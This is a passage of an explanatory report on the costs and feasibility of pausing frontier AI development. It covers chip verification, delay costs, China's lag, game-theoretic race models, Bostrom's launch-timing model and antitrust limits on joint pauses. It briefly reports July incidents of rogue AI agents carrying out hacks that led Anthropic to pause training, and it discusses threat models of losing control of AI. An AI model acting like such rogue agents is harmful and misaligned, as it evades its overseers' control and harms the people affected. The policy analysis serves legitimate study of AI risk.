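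Barnett would also discourage selling chips directly to small buyers and have them rent instead. The chips would then stay in large data centres, which are easier to inspect, but small companies would depend on cloud companies, some of which compete with them in AI.

### How countries could check each other

A country that stops training highly capable AI will want proof that its rivals have stopped too. Without their permission, it can learn a good deal from satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales. Inspectors would then visit declared sites and any others that looked suspicious.

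Barnett's precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust. The last of them, New START, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though the treaty did not expire until February 2026. A system that depends on inspections can therefore fail while its treaty is still in force.

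AI would be harder to inspect than missiles in some respects. A missile has few peaceful uses, but the same chips can train a forbidden model, run a bank's software or analyse military intelligence. Countries would also have to look for secret research into cheaper training methods. Barnett suggests regular interviews with leading researchers, who are still few enough that others might notice if several disappeared into a government project. Interviews would become much less useful if AI systems did the research.

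To stop a violation they had found, countries could impose sanctions or cut off chip supplies, and Barnett thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases. Barnett and Scher note that the threat of sabotage could work in place of a treaty only if each project were secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for rival governments to watch and damage it. A country that moved its chips underground might appear to be preparing to pull ahead of its rivals, which could provoke the attack it feared.

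### What weakens control over chips

Small hidden clusters become more dangerous as algorithms improve and training needs fewer chips. A year from now, at the rates of algorithmic progress Barnett cites, those 500 missing chips could do what takes between 1,500 and 30,000 today. An inspection system that was adequate when countries signed a treaty could miss a serious violation a year or two later, even if it found as many missing chips as before.

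Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange updates constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and send updates less often. A government that inspects only sites with more than 2,000 chips could miss ten sites with 1,000 each. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the regular data transfers, though a skilled developer might disguise them.

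A chip register also fails to detect remote access, because the chips stay where they are registered while someone in another country uses them. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To enforce this, officials need to know who the customers are, but a customer can conceal its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere. Renting does make enforcement easier in one way, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a smuggled chip has to be found before it can be recovered.

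Control over chips helps least once people have copied a dangerous model's weights, because even a small cluster can run them. A court can order a company to delete its copy, but the other copies would remain.

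## What does stopping cost in innovation and competition?

Even if everyone obeys an order to stop, people wait longer for useful products, the company that stops may lose customers and staff to rivals, its country may lose a technological lead, and new companies may be unable to enter the market. The size of each effect depends on who else stops.

| Cost | One company delays a model | One country halts | Every country halts |
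|---|---|---|---|
| Late benefits | Small if rivals sell similar models | Larger, though foreign models may fill the gap | All improvements wait |
| Lost revenue and staff | Domestic rivals can gain | Foreign rivals can gain | No rival gains |
| Lost national lead | Little, if domestic rivals continue | Grows with the length of the halt | None, if everyone obeys |
| Closed market | Smaller companies get time to catch up | Foreign companies get that time | Nobody can overtake today's leaders |

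### Late drugs and expensive reactors

The best evidence on delayed benefits comes from medicine. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, with little sign that the share of ineffective ones had dropped.

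The law probably caused only part of this fall. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules less. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, the stricter American rules roughly halved it.

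From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that let the regulator hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Much of the harm from licensing drugs therefore came from delays in approval, which more staff could shorten.

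Nuclear power is a less clear case. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of containment buildings for American reactors more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but that safety rules explained only part of the increase. Stopping can also cause deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from coal plants that replaced some of the reactors.

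When a company delays an AI model, its customers can keep using the previous one, whereas a patient may have no alternative to a delayed drug, and Germany's alternative to nuclear power was coal. The AI delays of 2026 also lasted weeks, while a drug takes years to reach patients. But regulators have better tests for drugs than for frontier models, and a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) points out that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation, but their success doesn't show how many useful products they would have made without it.

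### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

The "great cost" of OpenAI's summer slowdown included substantial engineering work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Before Anthropic delayed its pre-training run, it had already paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

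Neither company has put a dollar figure on these costs, and both have a reason to make their sacrifices sound large. A rough calculation suggests that the direct loss from a short delay is modest. In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. Its current models stayed on sale, so it lost only the revenue the new model would have added. If the new model would have increased revenue by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion.

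A company that is short of chips may also use some of those freed by a training pause to serve customers. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company, but the rise is poor evidence that stopping has no drawbacks. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was very capable, or thought it raised the chance of a rule that would also bind competitors. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption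 had also circulated all weekend, and the company had been public for less than two weeks.

Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic gains or loses by slowing down. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) argues that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. By contrast, in *跑得最快的AI公司，为什么主张定速*, a column for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Huang (2026) argues that Anthropic's revenue and its spending on computing both depend on its models continuing to improve, so pacing costs it no less than anyone else. Both could be right. A slowdown that binds every company would save each of them money on the race, but a company that slowed down alone for a long time would lose customers.

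Little public evidence shows that researchers leave because a company pauses. Some have left because their employers would not slow down, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety. Staffing for capability work is more clearly reduced when Anthropic moves technical employees to safety projects, because they can no longer spend their time making models more capable.

### How far behind China is

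Anthropic's delay did little to reduce the United States' lead over China, because OpenAI and Google could carry on. A halt by every American company would reduce it more. A six-week national pause would use up about a fifth of the average seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept working at the same speed.

China is much further behind in computing power. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their global dataset and China about 15%. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

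Chinese models would be more than seven months behind if only chips mattered. Chinese developers also have good methods of their own, can read published research, and can train on the answers of American models. They have also rented chips abroad. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if the American rule of 19 November completely cuts off those rentals, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

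This suggests that chip controls lengthen the lag, but nobody can observe what it would have been without them. The controls also give China a reason to improve its own chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models.

Supporters of a pause also have a reason to favor chip controls. If the controls stretched China's lag from seven months to ten, the United States could halt for three months and still be seven months ahead. But the controls would make China less willing to cooperate, and the United States would need China's cooperation for any pause longer than its lead. Amodei wants both controls and cooperation, and he welcomes the White House's plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

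### Newcomers

Privacy law is one area where researchers have measured how rules can keep small companies out. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied apps in Google's store around the time the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps were surely intrusive or barely used, but many harmless ones would have gone too.

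A frontier AI law would cover a handful of companies, so its effect on small developers shouldn't be this large. A licence favours companies that can easily pay for it, but a temporary halt on only the most capable models helps newcomers, because companies below the limit can keep improving while the leaders wait. A permanent limit would eventually stop the newcomers at the same level as the leaders, who would keep their advantage in customers, data and chips.

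### Why racing teams cut safety

People who oppose pausing alone say that it lets someone less careful win the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that can test this claim.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

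A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The team keeps cutting until the gain equals the loss:

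*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Every team reasons the same way, so they all cut back on safety and none gains an advantage. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause the disaster by cutting back on safety, but it gains just as much from cutting back.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, which means that complete safety costs half the range of capability.

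| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI development, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. The researchers were surprised to find that disaster also becomes more likely when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a weak team then has a reason to gamble and a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

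### Does a lone pause make the world less safe?

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity. If the leader has a capability of 1.5, its only rival has 1.1, and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose the leader insists on a safety level of 0.7. Its score falls to 0.8, and the rival can win with a safety level just below 0.3. The leader's extra caution has therefore raised the chance of disaster to just over 70%. But if enmity were 0.5, the rival would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly. The leader could then choose 0.7, or even 0.8, and still win.

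A lone pause by a follower has the opposite effect. If we add a third team with a capability of 0.9, set enmity back to 1 and have the second team drop out, the leader's lead grows from 0.4 to 0.6. The leader can then take more safety precautions and still stay ahead, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. In this model, therefore, a lone pause makes the world less safe only when a leader gives up more ground than its lead allows.

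The model omits some important factors. Its teams choose once and never react, and a company that pauses can't share what it learns about safety with the others. In the model, a team also doesn't lose influence over the field by stopping, but the prospect of losing influence was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its unilateral promise.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their pace of development at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and when the leading company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. They race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, in which case a leader may stop until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

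Slowing down together is more profitable for AI companies than racing only if the risk from racing is very high. Suppose racing would increase two companies' profits by 30% a year, while keeping development in step with safety would increase them by 15%. If the risk from racing is constant, it must exceed about 15% a year before slowing down together is more profitable. Companies that care only about their own profits would therefore accept a risk that almost anyone else would find appalling.

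In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The 2013 result seemingly contradicts this because the teams in that earlier model could not respond to each other at all. The newer assumption that companies can respond is closer to how the industry works, and it strengthens the case for outside evaluators who can report what companies have built internally.

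Models of AI races between countries differ on whether fear of a catastrophe holds anyone back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a moratorium serves both countries' interests if they think losing control would be harmful enough. In their Subversion scenario, the leader pauses but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are nearly level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, because it appears identically in every competitor's payoff and cancels out.

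Much depends on whether one country's restraint lowers the risk. A country gains no safety by waiting if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, but if slower work makes disaster less likely, the size of the disaster matters a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect that slower work would help, since racing leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing might also lead officials who fear falling behind to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

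### What a six-week delay has to achieve

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would produce $500 billion of benefit a year. A six-week delay would then cost about $58 billion. If the danger is a $10 trillion loss, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of that loss by more than about 0.6 percentage points ($58 billion divided by $10 trillion).

If the delay also has a 10% chance of handing the lead to a rival whose risk of causing the loss is 5 percentage points higher, that adds 10% × 5 = 0.5 points of risk. The delay then has to cut risk by about 1.1 points.

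Whether a six-week delay reduces the risk enough to be worthwhile depends on how fast safety work progresses. Suppose the risk starts at 10%. If a year of work would reduce it by a fifth, six weeks would reduce it by about 0.25 percentage points, too little to offset even the delay in benefits alone. If a year of work would halve the risk, six weeks would reduce it by about 0.77 points, enough to offset the delay in benefits but not the risk from the rival as well.

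The people in this dispute would change different inputs.

| Change to the example | Someone who might make it | Required cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.1 points |
| Only a tenth of the benefit really arrives late | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption | 0.6 points |
| The benefit is $5 trillion a year | Andreessen, who thinks delay kills | 6.3 points |
| A 30% chance of losing the lead to a rival whose risk is 10 points higher | Aschenbrenner, who fears an authoritarian lead | 3.6 points |
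| The rival is no more dangerous | MIRI, which thinks nobody can control superintelligence | 0.6 points |
| The loss is human extinction | Many advocates of a halt | 0.5 points |

The last row values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, so extinction costs $8 quadrillion. The delayed benefits then justify a risk of only about 0.0007 percentage points. The risk from the rival stays at 0.5 points, because a rival could also cause extinction. For people who mainly fear extinction, the money is almost irrelevant, and the disagreement is about whether someone more dangerous would take over.

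### The cost of delay in lives

If superintelligence could cure ageing, the harm from delaying it may be better measured in lives than in money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, a six-week delay would mean about 7 million more deaths. That is roughly 0.09% of the people alive, so the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

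Bostrom's simplest model gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If they had to choose between launching it now and never, launching would lengthen the average life unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded 97%. People can also wait for safer methods, however. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If that work removes a fifth of the risk each year, the answer is about 10%. Starting from a 20% risk, people should wait a little over three years. If it removes only 5% a year, they should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. If it removes 90% a year, 15 months is enough.

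Bostrom advises building quickly and then pausing, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. On this view, Anthropic's delay before pre-training came at a less useful stage. The advice assumes that the developer can contain the finished system and secure its weights, which the incidents of 2026 make doubtful.

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse the next one. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Better chips and methods could pile up during a long pause, causing AI to advance suddenly afterwards. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leader is far enough ahead to take one, partly because it ends when a competitor catches up.

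Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would not accept a large risk of extinction for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also objects to leaving out future generations. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside an analysis focused on extinction for future work "which might never get done".

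Like Bostrom, Binder (2021) found that a gamble could be rational. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, he was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking for humanity as a whole. He warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A company's leaders may therefore be willing to launch sooner than the public would want, even if they expect to share the danger.

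### When rivals agree to slow down

A joint pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but it may be illegal. In September, Altman told employees that OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other companies, though he admitted that some might refuse. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and it allows people harmed to sue for three times their losses. An agreement not to train or sell better models closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

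Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that its members should not compete on price because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that the association could not defend its rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed with each other to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

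Regulators have also taken action against companies over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the American government sued the largest carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might distinguish a pause meant to make AI safer from agreements that made cars dirtier, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that.

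Companies can still lawfully pause on their own or jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. An agreement to use the same safety test is easier to defend than one on when to release a model, particularly if outsiders help write the test and any company can use it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would object to a plan, but a state or a customer could still sue. European law can exempt an agreement that brings technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit.

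Congress could provide firmer protection by exempting pauses from antitrust law when a public agency approves and supervises them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate with protection from antitrust claims. An exemption for AI should cover only the pause, so that companies can't use the same meetings to discuss prices or divide up customers.

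### Making a stop cheaper

Shared standards would shorten the delays from checking models. If five regulators each need 30 days for tests and work one after another, testing delays a release by 150 days. If they accept one another's results, the delay falls to 30 days. The evidence from drug regulation also supports paying for enough reviewers, and companies with billions in revenue can afford the fees.

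Exempting small developers protects newcomers, but the rule has to define "small". California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This limit spares a start-up with few customers, even though it could train a dangerous model with investors' money. A regulator could instead exempt small companies from paperwork but require developers of any size to test a model that exceeds a capability threshold.

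Short, renewable pauses are cheaper than one long pause if the danger may pass quickly. Suppose each six-week pause costs $58 billion and has a 50% chance of solving the problem. A fixed 24-week pause costs about $231 billion. If officials can renew a six-week pause up to three times but end it once the problem is solved, the expected cost is about $108 billion, with the same 94% chance of success. The saving depends on officials being willing to end the pause, so anyone who wants a renewal should have to show what is still unsafe and what another six weeks would fix.
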